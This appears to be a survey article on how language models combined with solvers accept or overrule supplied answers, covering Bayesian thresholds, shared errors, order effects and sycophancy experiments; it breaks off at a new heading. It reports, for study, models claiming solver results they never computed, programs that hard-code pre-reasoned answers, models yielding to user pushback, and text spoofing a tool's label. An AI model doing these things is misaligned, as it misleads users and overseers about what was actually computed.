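# Solver output as feedback or as prompt: when language models accept or overrule a supplied answer

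## How a solver's answer reaches a language model

A large language model is a neural network that answers a question by generating text, one piece at a time. A solver is a program outside the language model that derives or checks an answer by fixed rules, such as a theorem prover, a constraint solver, a plan checker, or an interpreter that runs computer code. Language models can handle loosely worded questions but make mistakes in long calculations and searches. Solvers don't make those mistakes, but they accept only problems written in a formal notation. Since about 2022, researchers have combined the two so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

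A combined system can pass the solver's answer straight to the user or give it to the language model, which may repeat it or give a different one. A supplied answer is one that enters the model's context from outside, and it may be right or wrong. The model adopts a supplied answer if its final answer is the same and overrules it if its final answer differs. This raises the questions of which arrangement of model and solver produces better answers, and what determines whether a model adopts or overrules a supplied answer.

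### One puzzle in three steps

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem small enough to follow by hand. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3. Ann is to the left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1. Suppose a user asks where Ann sits.

The first step is formalization: the language model translates the problem from ordinary language into notation that the solver can process. With a, b and c for the three chair numbers, the result is

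a, b, c ∈ {1, 2, 3};  a ≠ b, a ≠ c, b ≠ c;  a < b;  c ≠ 1.

The three inequalities in the middle are not in the puzzle. The model had to add the assumption that no two people share a chair.

Next comes solving. A common choice is Z3, a Microsoft program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical formulas can all be true together. Z3 returns "satisfiable", optionally with values that make the formulas true, or "unsatisfiable". As *Sequent-Prover* (2026) explains, it can also return "unknown", when its procedure is incomplete or runs out of time, or an error message, when the input does not parse. For the seating puzzle it might return a = 1, b = 2, c = 3. That proves only that one such seating exists. To find out whether Ann must sit in chair 1, the system adds the formula a ≠ 1 and calls Z3 again. This time the result is "unsatisfiable": with Ann in chair 2, Bob takes chair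 3 and Cy lands in the forbidden chair 1, and with Ann in chair 3 there is no chair to her right for Bob. (The same test on Bob's chair settles nothing, because chairs 2 and 3 both work.)

Finally, the system puts the result into words and tells the user that Ann sits in chair 1. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) call the three steps formalization, decision and narration. They point out that the solver's guarantee covers only the decision, so the narration can also fail to convey a correct verdict.

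### From fixed pipelines to models that see the result

In the early systems, the solver's output was the final answer. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the code model Codex write a short Python program for each word problem. If Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, the program multiplies, subtracts and prints 8. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school problems, this method scored 72.0%, against 65.6% for chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before answering. When the researchers replaced one number in each question with a much larger one, PAL scored 61.2% and chain of thought scored 23.1%. They ran each program once, at the end, for simplicity, but noted that a system could also run the code in pieces and feed the results back to the model.

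*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) did the same for logic problems, with a different solver for each of four problem types. Simple rules, or a language model where rules were not enough, turned the solver's output into one of the answer options. *Logic-LM++* (Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna, 2024) describes this step as plain pattern matching. Logic-LM took the answer from the language model's own reasoning only when the formulas would not run. *SatLM* (2023), a similar pipeline, tested how much the solver contributes by having the model write the formulas and then give the answer without a solver. Accuracy fell to about that of ordinary prompting.

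Pipelines like these adopt every answer the solver returns, so the model has no chance to accept or reject it. The model does have that chance in later designs, which use tool output for final answers and also as feedback for checking and revising, in the terms of *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026).

In tool-integrated reasoning, for instance, the model writes code partway through its reasoning, an interpreter runs it, and the model continues with the result added to the text. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, used a language model to audit more than 32,000 such cases from mathematics. Between 40% and 60% of the wrongly answered cases contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the tool's result, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept to its own reasoning. One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance between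 the origin and a parabola. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model had reasoned its way to 18 and answered 18. For every model and dataset examined, the model had overruled a correct tool result in at least 15% of all errors. That figure covers only wrong answers, so it leaves out cases where the model answered correctly by overruling a wrong result.

Xu and colleagues also tried a remedy. Their method measures the model's confidence in its code from the probabilities of the tokens (word fragments), then inserts an instruction to accept the result or think again. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model.

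### Position, content and source label

A designer can give the model the solver's output together with the question, before the model has answered (prompt placement), or after the model has answered, with that answer still in view (feedback placement). For the seating puzzle, prompt placement means the question already includes the line "a solver found that Ann sits in chair 1". In feedback placement, the model first answers, say, chair 2, and then receives the same line. *Feedback Friction* (2025) shows a typical layout over several rounds, in which the context holds the original question and every earlier answer, each with a label and the feedback it received. Tool-integrated reasoning falls between the two placements, since the model has not yet answered but may already be leaning toward an answer.

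Studies that place a solver's output in different positions usually also differ in its content or source label. The content may be an answer ("chair 1"), a bare verdict that the model's answer is right or wrong, or an explanation of the mistake. The source label, the stated origin of the information, may be a tool, a user or the model's own reflection. Trials that put the output in the prompt often supply an answer, while trials that give it as feedback often supply a checker's verdict. A difference in their results may therefore have nothing to do with position.

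Feedback also gives the model a second attempt, which can help by itself. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026) reports gains from symbolic feedback on causal formulas but acknowledges that some of the gain may come from asking again rather than from what the checker found.

Better designs hold everything fixed but one factor. In one experiment, *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) inserted the same misleading clue, word for word, and changed only the wrapper around it. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) varied two factors at once. When its checker, a language model with access to tools, flagged one of GPT-4o's answers as incorrect, GPT-4o used the feedback either to write a new solution or to edit the old one. The feedback contained a verdict alone, a verdict with the reason for the error, or a verdict with the reason and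 a suggested fix.

| Accuracy (%) | MATH (mathematics) | ProverQA (logic) | StrategyQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 69.4 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Fresh solution, verdict only | 69.7 | 76.0 | 84.3 |
| Fresh solution, verdict and reason | 74.9 | 77.0 | 85.6 |
| Fresh solution, verdict, reason and fix | 73.4 | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Edited answer, verdict only | 71.7 | 77.3 | 84.7 |
| Edited answer, verdict and reason | 72.3 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
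| Edited answer, verdict, reason and fix | 72.6 | 74.3 | 83.8 |

Han and colleagues conclude that a fresh solution is consistently better than an edit. Their figures support this only when the feedback includes a reason. When the feedback was only a verdict, editing did better on all three datasets. On the logic problems, a fuller explanation made the edited answers worse than no feedback. Most of these gaps are small, and the checker was often wrong (it judged 77% of the logic solutions correctly). Still, the effect of position seems to depend on what the model is given to read, so quoting a single figure for it could mislead.

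### How a sound solver supplies a wrong answer

A solver is sound if whatever it returns follows from the formulas it received. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the formulas match the user's question. Suppose the model mixes up left and right in the seating puzzle and writes b < a instead of a < b. Bob is then in chair 1 in every permitted seating, and the solver will correctly prove from these formulas that Ann is not in chair 1.

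Pan and colleagues found this mistake in a real system, Logic-LM, where GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and produced a reversed constraint. They also reported how often formalizations ran and how often those that ran gave the right answer. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by human experts, 79.9% of GPT-4's formalizations ran, and 80.4% of those gave the right answer. On law-school admission questions, only 32.6% ran, and 60.0% of those were right. The gap between running and being right is clearest on PrOntoQA, a synthetic dataset with simple sentences, where every formalization ran but accuracy was 83.2%. GPT-4 with chain of thought and no solver reached 98.8% on the same dataset.

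Error messages are of limited use against this, because a formula with the wrong meaning produces none. When Logic-LM returned error messages to GPT-4 for repair, the share of FOLIO formulas that ran rose to 85.8%, but accuracy among them fell to 79.9%. Repair can also introduce errors, as in a case from Kirtania and colleagues where it turned "No young person teaches" into "all young people teach". In their method, the language model compares the old and new formulas with the original text and keeps the better version. This raised accuracy from 79.9% to 85.8% among the FOLIO formulas that ran.

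Formalizations also go wrong by omission. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five language models translate clauses from real confidentiality agreements into logic, then used Z3 to test whether one statement followed from another. One clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. This implies that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, provided that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. A lawyer may take that condition for granted, but a solver cannot use it unless the formulas include it. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 71 moved from "follows" to "neutral". Even against the strict labels, Z3 missed conclusions that did follow because the formulas lacked something, in 27.3% of examples with formulas by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model,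 and in 5.4% with formulas by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A label attributing an answer to a solver does not prove that a solver produced it. In the same study, Wang and colleagues also prompted each model to classify the examples by running the solver on its formulas. The models produced results that differed from Z3's actual output, without having carried out the formal reasoning.

Less obviously, a solver's answer can be wrong because the program contains an answer that the model had already worked out. For the seating puzzle, such a program might only print "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3". It would run, and its output would look like a computed result. Amonkar and colleagues looked for such cases in 2,000 outputs from three open reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before the program. Although the models had instructions to leave the solving to the program, 85% of the traces contained attempts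 to solve the problem.

Most of the programs computed the answer anew. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) inherited something from the trace. Only 47 of these printed a ready-made answer, 40 of them from one model on one meeting-planning task. The others fixed part of the answer in advance or steered the search towards it. Inheritance is harmful when the trace is wrong. In those cases, none of the 19 programs with a ready-made answer produced a correct output, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. However, 37 of those 84 still printed the same wrong answer as the trace. The same model wrote both the trace and the program, so agreement between model and solver is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

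Warnings in the prompt reduced the solving in the trace by only about a quarter. Replacing the names, times and places in the problem with placeholders, and giving the program the real values only when it ran, removed 97% of the solving with no loss of accuracy. The test covered two scheduling tasks, where such details are easy to separate from the structure of the problem.

### Which problems solvers help with

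*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compared GPT-4o's accuracy with and without solvers. The largest gain was on Zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house with which pet, and which require repeated trial and backtracking. Accuracy rose from 28.2% with chain of thought to 71.7% with a Python constraint solver and one worked example in the prompt. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 94.6% without a solver to 87.7% with a Python program and no worked example. On science questions that rely on unstated everyday knowledge, it fell from 81.8% to 27.4% with a solver. So a solver helps when the search is large and the problem text states nearly everything that matters.

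Which problems are better handed to a solver changes as models improve. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three planning tasks and Zebra-type puzzles. Formalization, in which the model writes a program for a solver, did worse than answering directly in 15 of 24 model-task pairings according to the abstract, and in 16 according to the detailed results. It also didn't scale as hoped. In most pairings examined, it was less than half as accurate on the problems with the most constraints as on those with the fewest. Most errors of meaning came from constraints that were written incorrectly rather than left out.

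### Four combinations of right and wrong

For any single question the model alone may be right or wrong, and so may the solver. Take 100 questions that divide like this:

| | Solver right | Solver wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 50 | 10 |
| Model wrong | 30 | 10 |

A model scores 50 + 10 = 60 if it never defers to the solver and 50 + 30 = 80 if it always does. A perfect chooser, which takes the right answer whenever either side has it, scores 90. None of them can answer the last 10 questions correctly, assuming the model finds no new answers.

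Suppose instead that the model decides case by case, accepting 70% of the useful corrections and 40% of the harmful ones. A change from a wrong answer to a right one after outside input is a rescue, and a change from right to wrong is a harmful flip. The model makes 21 of 30 possible rescues and 4 of 10 possible harmful flips, so it scores 60 + 21 − 4 = 77. It has some ability to tell good corrections from bad, and it beats its unaided score by 17 points, but it still does worse than blind deference. Refusing a useful correction lowers the score by as much as accepting a harmful one, and there are three times as many useful corrections. To beat 80 while accepting 70% of the useful corrections, the model would have to accept fewer than 10% of the harmful ones. With a weaker solver, blind deference would lose its advantage, and a simple formula gives the reliability at which that happens.

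Measured cases show the same mixture of gains and losses. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReVision*, tested Qwen3.5-397B on 11,572 questions about images, with and without web search and a Python interpreter. Accuracy was 57.8% without the tools and 60.1% with them. Adding the tools changed the answer from right to wrong on 9.7% of all questions, which implies that about 12% changed from wrong to right. Choosing the correct answer whenever either run produced it would have given an accuracy close to 70%. Pan and colleagues reached 64.7% by letting the model request a fresh look, with the tools switched off, at the image and the collected evidence. The tools did not cause every reversal, because the answers came from separate runs, and two runs without tools would also disagree on some questions.

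## How much weight a supplied answer deserves

Whether a model should adopt a supplied answer depends on how plausible the answer was beforehand and how often the source would produce it by mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, combines the two and provides a benchmark for judging what models do.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Suppose a model answering a question with four options gives A a probability of 90% and divides the other 10% evenly among B, C and D. An answer's prior support is the probability the model gives it before seeing any outside input, so B has a prior support of 3.3%. A solver then returns B. On questions like this one, the solver returns the right answer 80% of the time and each of the three wrong options 6.7% of the time.

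There are three ways this could have come about:

- B is correct and the solver found it: 3.3% × 80% = 2.7%.
- A is correct and the solver made a mistake: 90% × 6.7% = 6.0%.
- C or D is correct and the solver made a mistake: 6.7% × 6.7% = 0.4%.

Together these come to 9.1%. A's share of that total is 66% and B's is 29%, so the model should keep A. With a better solver the balance shifts:

| Solver's reliability | A | B | C or D |
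|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| 95% | 31% | 66% | 2% |

A shorter calculation uses odds. Let r be the solver's reliability and v the share of its errors that land on B when A is correct. Then

odds of B against A afterwards = odds beforehand × r / ((1 − r) × v).

The odds beforehand are 1 to 27, and v is 1/3. The multiplier is 12 at 80% reliability, 27 at 90% and 57 at 95%, so 90% is the break-even point. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the logarithm of this rule as its standard for a rational receiver of evidence. When the model's remaining probability and the solver's errors are both spread evenly over the other options, the break-even reliability equals the model's confidence in its own answer, however many options there are.

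A model can overrule the solver and still take its answer into account. The 80% solver's answer lowers the model's confidence in A from 90% to 66%. If the solver had returned A, confidence would have risen to 99%. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) describe the same effect, which they call synergy, among people who exchange probabilities. Agreement can leave someone more confident than either party was at the start, which makes sense if each has evidence the other lacks. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a rule of this kind that, for opinions about objective chances, in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

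The even spread matters a good deal. If the model's remaining 10% were all on B, the prior odds of B against A would be 1 to 9, and the 80% solver would make B the better answer, at 57%. If instead the solver returned B every time it erred on a question whose answer was A, v would be 1 and the solver would need to be more than 96.4% reliable to make B the better answer.

A bare verdict must also come from a very reliable source to change the answer. If a checker that is right 80% of the time reports only that A is wrong, the probability of A falls to 69%, and B, C and D rise to about 10% each. The checker would again have to be more than 96.4% reliable for any of them to overtake A, because the verdict doesn't indicate which alternative to choose.

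### Mixing two beliefs in log-odds

Zhao and colleagues, in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, start from a different picture, in which the model moves part of the way from its own belief to the belief that the tool suggests. They measure belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. For the correct answer, with the wrong answers lumped together, the rule is

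revised log-odds = (1 − λ) × log-odds before the tool + λ × log-odds suggested by the tool.

The weight λ runs from 0 (ignore the tool) to 1 (follow it entirely). The rule comes from requiring minimal change, meaning that the revised belief should stay as close as possible to both starting beliefs, with λ setting how much closeness to each counts. If there are two options, and the model gives the correct answer 90% while the tool-conditioned belief gives it 20%, a weight of 0.5 produces 60%. A weight of 0.8 produces 34%, which is a harmful flip.

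Under their threshold theorem, λ should be zero when the log-odds the tool suggests for the correct answer, averaged over its varying outputs, are no higher than the model's own. Any positive weight then raises the expected log loss, which is large when the correct answer has a low probability. If the average is higher than the model's log-odds, a small enough positive weight lowers the expected loss. The proof starts from the slope of the expected loss at λ = 0, which is −(1 − p) × (average suggested log-odds − the model's log-odds), where p is the model's probability for the correct answer. The loss curve is also convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, so if it starts level or rising it can't dip later.

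Suppose a solver is right 80% of the time on questions with two options, and the tool-conditioned belief gives 80% to whatever answer the solver returns. Under that belief, the log-odds of the correct answer are 1.39 when the solver is right and −1.39 when it is wrong. The average is 0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 70%. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 90% should put no weight on this tool. For a model that gives it 60%, the best weight is about one half.

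This looks stricter than Bayes' rule, under which the 90% model would still use the same solver. Its confidence would rise to 97% when the solver agreed and drop to 69% when it disagreed, and its average log loss would fall from 0.105 to 0.095. The two results differ because the tool-conditioned belief in the example discards the model's prior, and mixing then averages the two beliefs, whereas Bayes' rule adds up the evidence. If the tool-conditioned belief were itself a proper Bayesian update, the log-odds of the correct answer would not fall on average, and there would be no reason to ignore the tool. Zero weight is therefore right for a model that replaces its belief or misreads the evidence, but a tool less reliable than the model can still be useful.

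Zhao and colleagues give an example of such a misreading. One multiple-choice question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Before using a tool, the model gave 99% to the correct option, which accepted both the number 98,770 and the equivalent expression C(85,3). Python returned 98,770 for each and confirmed that they were equal. The model then switched to an option containing only the number, reasoning that a single value was more direct, and gave that option 99%. The log-odds of the correct answer had fallen from 4.6 to −4.6 or lower. Under the mixing rule, they could fall that far only if the tool-conditioned belief was at least that low, even though the tool's output supported the correct option. The "belief suggested by the tool" must therefore mean the model's interpretation of the output, which can be very different from what the output shows.

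### The reliability a source must exceed

The mixing rule deals with probabilities inside the model. Kawada and Kellis derive a second threshold from accuracies that anyone can measure from outside:

- G is the model's accuracy with no supplied answer.
- P⁺ is its accuracy when the supplied answer is correct.
- P⁻ is its accuracy when the supplied answer is wrong.

If the source is right with probability r, the model's accuracy with the source is r × P⁺ + (1 − r) × P⁻. When P⁺ is larger than P⁻, this exceeds G exactly when

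r > (G − P⁻) / (P⁺ − P⁻).

As an invented example, an easy type of question might have G = 0.75, P⁻ = 0.25 and P⁺ = 0.95. The threshold is then 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. A source that is right 80% of the time raises accuracy to 81%, and one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 67%.

For a hard type with G = 0.05, P⁻ = 0.15 and P⁺ = 0.60, the threshold is −0.10 / 0.45 = −0.22. Reliability can't be negative, so every source helps, even one that is always wrong. A wrong answer can help when it is close to the right one or when it prompts the model to recalculate. Kawada and Kellis found such cases in arithmetic, with wrong answers that were near misses. If even correct answers lower the model's accuracy, the threshold exceeds 1 and no source helps.

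The formula also applies to the 100 questions in the earlier example, where the model alone was right on 60 and the solver on 80. A model that always defers has P⁺ = 1 and P⁻ = 0, so its threshold is G, or 60%. The model that accepted 70% of useful corrections and 40% of harmful ones has P⁺ = 0.89 and P⁻ = 0.30, so its threshold is 51%. If those rates stayed the same with weaker solvers, this selective model would be more accurate than the one that always defers once the solver's reliability fell below about 73%.

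Kawada and Kellis interpret a threshold outside the range from 0 to 1 as a sign that the receiver is not rational. They rely on I. J. Good's 1967 result that free information never lowers expected accuracy for someone who uses Bayes' rule and has a correct picture of the source. That result supports their interpretation of thresholds above 1, but not of negative thresholds, which mean only that the source helps at any reliability. For instance, someone torn between 127 and 543 can reasonably settle on 127 after hearing 128 from a source that is often off by one.

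### Why no rule about the source alone is best

A designer might want a simple policy, such as always consulting the solver if it is right at least 60% of the time. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time on both the easy and the hard questions above, and that each type makes up half of the questions.

| | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never consult | 75% | 5% | 40% |
| Always consult | 67% | 42% | 54.5% |
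| Consult on hard questions only | 75% | 42% | 58.5% |

The source is equally reliable on both types of question, so the designer must decide when to consult it based on the model's own accuracy on each type. The best rule compares the source's reliability with a threshold that depends on the model's competence on the question. Kawada and Kellis prove more generally that any rule that considers only the source loses accuracy if the source's reliability is above this threshold for some questions and below it for others.

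The loss of accuracy from always consulting a source may be modest. In arithmetic tests of nine models, with a source that was right 80% of the time and otherwise nearly right, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points compared with the best rule, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. With a source that good, a designer who can't estimate the model's competence on each question would do better to consult it every time.

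### Errors that solver and model share

One solver can mislead a model more than another with the same error rate. Kawada and Kellis use the sum 4 × 28 + 15, whose answer is 127. A model can easily find the last digit, since 4 × 8 + 5 = 37 ends in 7. This check rules out 138 but not 137, which is also wrong. If a solver's wrong answers had random last digits, only one in ten would pass, so passing would multiply the odds that the answer is right by ten. If the solver's typical mistake were to be off by exactly ten, passing would be no evidence that the answer is right. Such a solver is even more misleading if the model also tends to answer 137, because it then confirms the model's own mistake.

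Suppose two solvers are each wrong on 20% of questions. The first makes random errors, and the model adopts 30% of them. The second makes errors that the model already rates as plausible, and the model adopts 80% of them. The model therefore adopts a wrong answer on 6% of questions with the first solver and 16% with the second. Kawada and Kellis prove that shared errors do at least as much harm as random ones, provided that the model's rate of adopting an answer never falls as its prior support for that answer rises. Shared errors also lower P⁻, which raises the reliability threshold that the source must exceed. In the easy example, a drop in P⁻ from 0.25 to 0.10 raises the threshold from 0.71 to 0.76.

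A separate problem arises when the solver and the model fail on the same questions, even if their wrong answers differ. If the model is right on 60 of 100 questions and the solver on 80, always picking the correct answer when either has it would give a score between 80 and 100, depending on how many of the solver's 20 errors fall on questions the model gets right. If none do, the score is 80, and the model adds nothing to the solver.

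Agreement is weaker evidence when the model and the solver make the same errors. In the four-option example, agreement from the 80% solver raised confidence in A from 90% to 99%. If the solver always chose A when it missed a question whose answer wasn't A, agreement would raise confidence only to 97%, leaving about three times the chance of error.

Research on language models that check one another shows that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found substantially higher agreement among models that are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each claim with its logical opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The method cannot detect cases where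 both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A theorem prover does not share a language model's error patterns, but it works from formulas that a language model wrote, so shared errors can still reach a sound solver's output, as in some of the programs Amonkar and colleagues examined.

### Why the order of arrival should not matter

Under Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own factor, and the order does not matter. A rational receiver should therefore end with the same belief whether the solver's output comes with the question (prompt placement) or after a first answer (feedback placement). If a model's answers differ between the two placements even though the content and source label are the same, position is affecting the answers in a way the evidence does not justify.

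There is an exception when the timing carries information. Some systems send feedback only after a checker has found an error, so receiving any message is evidence against the first answer.

In Kawada and Kellis's model of evidence, the order of messages matters. Each message multiplies the receiver's log-odds by a weight, then adds a term for or against the supplied answer. Bayes' rule corresponds to a weight of 1. (With two options, the mixing rule has the same form, with a weight of 1 − λ and an added term of λ times the suggested log-odds.) In arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to their earlier beliefs.

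Suppose the weight on the existing log-odds is 0.5 and answer B starts at log-odds of −2, or 12%. One message raises B's log-odds by 3 and another lowers them by 3. If the favourable message comes first, the log-odds go from −2 to 2 and back to −2, or 12%. If it comes last, they go from −2 to −4 and then to 1, or 73%. A Bayesian would finish at 12% in either order. The latest message counts for more than earlier ones when the weight is below 1, and for less when it is above 1.

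An exact copy of an earlier message contains no new evidence, so a rational receiver ignores it, but the mixing rule gives it weight again. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every round gives at least some fixed weight to a context that favours a wrong answer, even a strong correct belief eventually collapses. With a weight of 0.3 and a context that gives the correct answer a probability of only 20%, a 90% belief in that answer falls to 75%, then 59%, then 46% over three rounds. That might be reasonable if each round brought independent evidence, but if each round repeats the same mistaken clue, the model has counted that clue three times.

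### How people weigh advice

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. In a judge-advisor experiment, one person (the judge) estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate and may then revise. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A judge who first guesses that a distance is 100 kilometres, is advised that it is 200 and settles on 139 has given the advice a weight of 0.39. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found the same average weight across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. If the two estimates are independent and equally good, the best weight is 0.5, so people tend to give advice too little weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. The true average may be lower, because the data showed signs of publication bias and studies usually record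 a move away from the advice as zero.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two proposed causes. People may stay too close to their first estimate, and they know their own reasons but not the advisor's. People also give more weight to advisors with better reputations. Bailey and colleagues found average weights of 32% when an advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* reports that people also use advice more when they have paid for it, even if free advice is equally good. In both cases, the source label influences the judge separately from the advice itself.

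An average weight can hide how individuals respond to advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response, but people often kept their own estimate unchanged and sometimes adopted the advice outright. A model answering a multiple-choice question can't compromise, so these weights don't apply directly. The direction of the bias also depends on the task. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* notes that people consistently underuse advice, but when they revise probabilities they sometimes give too much weight to their earlier beliefs and sometimes too little.

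Making people more sceptical does not necessarily make them more accurate. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked participants to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI model. When participants always saw a second opinion as well, they accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. It made little difference whether the second opinion was described as coming from another person or another AI model. A change that makes a language model less likely to accept its solver's answers could fail in the same way, because the model might keep more of its own wrong answers as well as more of its right ones.

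### Where the theory could fail

The Bayesian example assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, the break-even reliability is 70%, and the model should adopt the answer from the 80% reliable solver after all. An overconfident model would still reject too many corrections even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

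The solver's error rate is often unknown, but to weigh a single message, the model needs only an estimate of the solver's average reliability. If the solver is equally likely to be 60% or 99% reliable, the model should treat it as 79.5% reliable. The problem is misjudging that average, which is easy because reliability varies with the type of question, as it did between datasets for Logic-LM. A model that sees only "the solver returned B" would have to recognize the type of question and know how formalization usually goes wrong there, and few prompts supply that information.

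The source label may also be false. Kawada and Kellis show that if a user can write exactly the same text as a tool, it is impossible to tell from the text which of them wrote it. A model that trusts tools more than users will then give the same extra trust to anyone who imitates a tool. They propose verifying the origin outside the text, for example with a cryptographic tag that only the real tool can produce.

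Both 2026 thresholds are easier to calculate after the fact than to use. The one in Zhao and colleagues' theorem depends on the model's probability for the correct answer, which nobody knows while the question is open. A model that is 99% confident should reject a weak tool's help if the model is right and accept it if the model is wrong, but its confidence is the same in both cases. For practical use, Zhao and colleagues instead measure how concentrated the final answer probabilities are, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

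The reliability formula requires test questions with known answers, and it assumes that P⁺ and P⁻ stay the same when the source's reliability changes. This assumption would fail if the model learned to accept answers more often from a good solver than from a bad one, or if a new solver made different kinds of mistakes.

Finally, Bayes' rule assumes that the model's initial belief already reflects everything that follows from the question, but real models do not work out every consequence at once. A supplied answer can lead a model to recheck a step or apply a constraint it had missed, and the new reasoning may justify a revision that the solver's reliability alone would not. A model that adopts an answer from an unreliable source is therefore not necessarily giving the source too much weight. To test whether it is, an experimenter has to hold the supplied information fixed and vary only its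 presentation.

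## Experiments that change only how the information is presented

Such experiments need a baseline, because language models change some of their answers even without new information. Their output is partly random, and a small difference in the prompt can change the answer when the choice is close. Suppose a model changes 30% of its answers after a solver disagrees with it, but would have changed 20% if asked the same question again. The solver's output then accounts for a net change of 10 percentage points.

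### What happens when a model is simply asked again

Huang and Zhang (2026) made this comparison in every measurement in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They took a transcript containing a question and the model's answer, added one line in which a user pushed back, and asked for the answer again. In the control, they deleted only the user's line. They measured the line's effect as the share of answers that changed with it minus the share that changed without it. They ran about 760,000 such replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 240 short moral scenarios and a set of arithmetic problems.

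Some models changed many answers in the control. Anthropic's haiku-4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on some of the arithmetic problems, and a study without a control would have counted all of those changes as giving in to the user.

Subtracting the control does not remove every distortion. Huang and Zhang also filled the transcript with answers that the model had produced but rarely gave. An opposing opinion then raised the rate at which models changed their answers by 33 to 77 points in nine of ten models, and its wording made little difference. The models were mostly returning to their usual answers. This effect could also inflate results for solver feedback, because many systems send feedback only after a wrong answer. Some wrong answers are slips by a model that usually gets the question right, and almost any message might then lead it to correct them.

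The measured effect also depends on the mix of questions. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's own repeated answers were almost evenly split than on scenarios where they always agreed. For Anthropic's sonnet-5, the effect was 92 points on the ten most evenly split scenarios and 26 points on average. Two studies of the same model could therefore report very different rates just because one used harder questions.

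The content of the lines had a separate effect. Some lines stated the opposite verdict as the user's opinion, while others disputed the model's answer without stating a verdict. Because there were only two possible verdicts, both kinds of line implied the same alternative. Yet OpenAI's gpt-5-mini moved by 38 points after a fairly confident opinion and by 5 points after a mild dispute, whereas haiku-4.5 moved by 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the rankings by response to opinions and by response to disputes were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). A model that readily adopts a supplied answer may thus be unmoved by a dispute that supplies none, and vice versa.

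When models revise their work, much of the improvement can also come from trying again without feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well a large and a small model improved flawed responses with and without a user's feedback. On natural conversations, the large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without, while the small model fixed it in 53% and 26%. On responses with deliberately inserted flaws, the rates were 96% and 86% for the large model and 78% and 43% for the small one. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed every repair to the feedback, including those the model could make without it. The feedback still helped in every comparison, and it helped the small model more.

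*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found cases where feedback added nothing. On planning puzzles, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5-mini scored best when the experiment saved their progress and asked them to continue, without telling them what had gone wrong. Gemini-2.5-Pro's best score was 18%, which it also reached with one combination of prompt and detailed feedback. GPT-5-Thinking did benefit from the content of the feedback with one style of prompt, solving 68% of the puzzles when the messages were most helpful. But with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, its score fell as the messages became more informative.

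### Hiding the model's first answer

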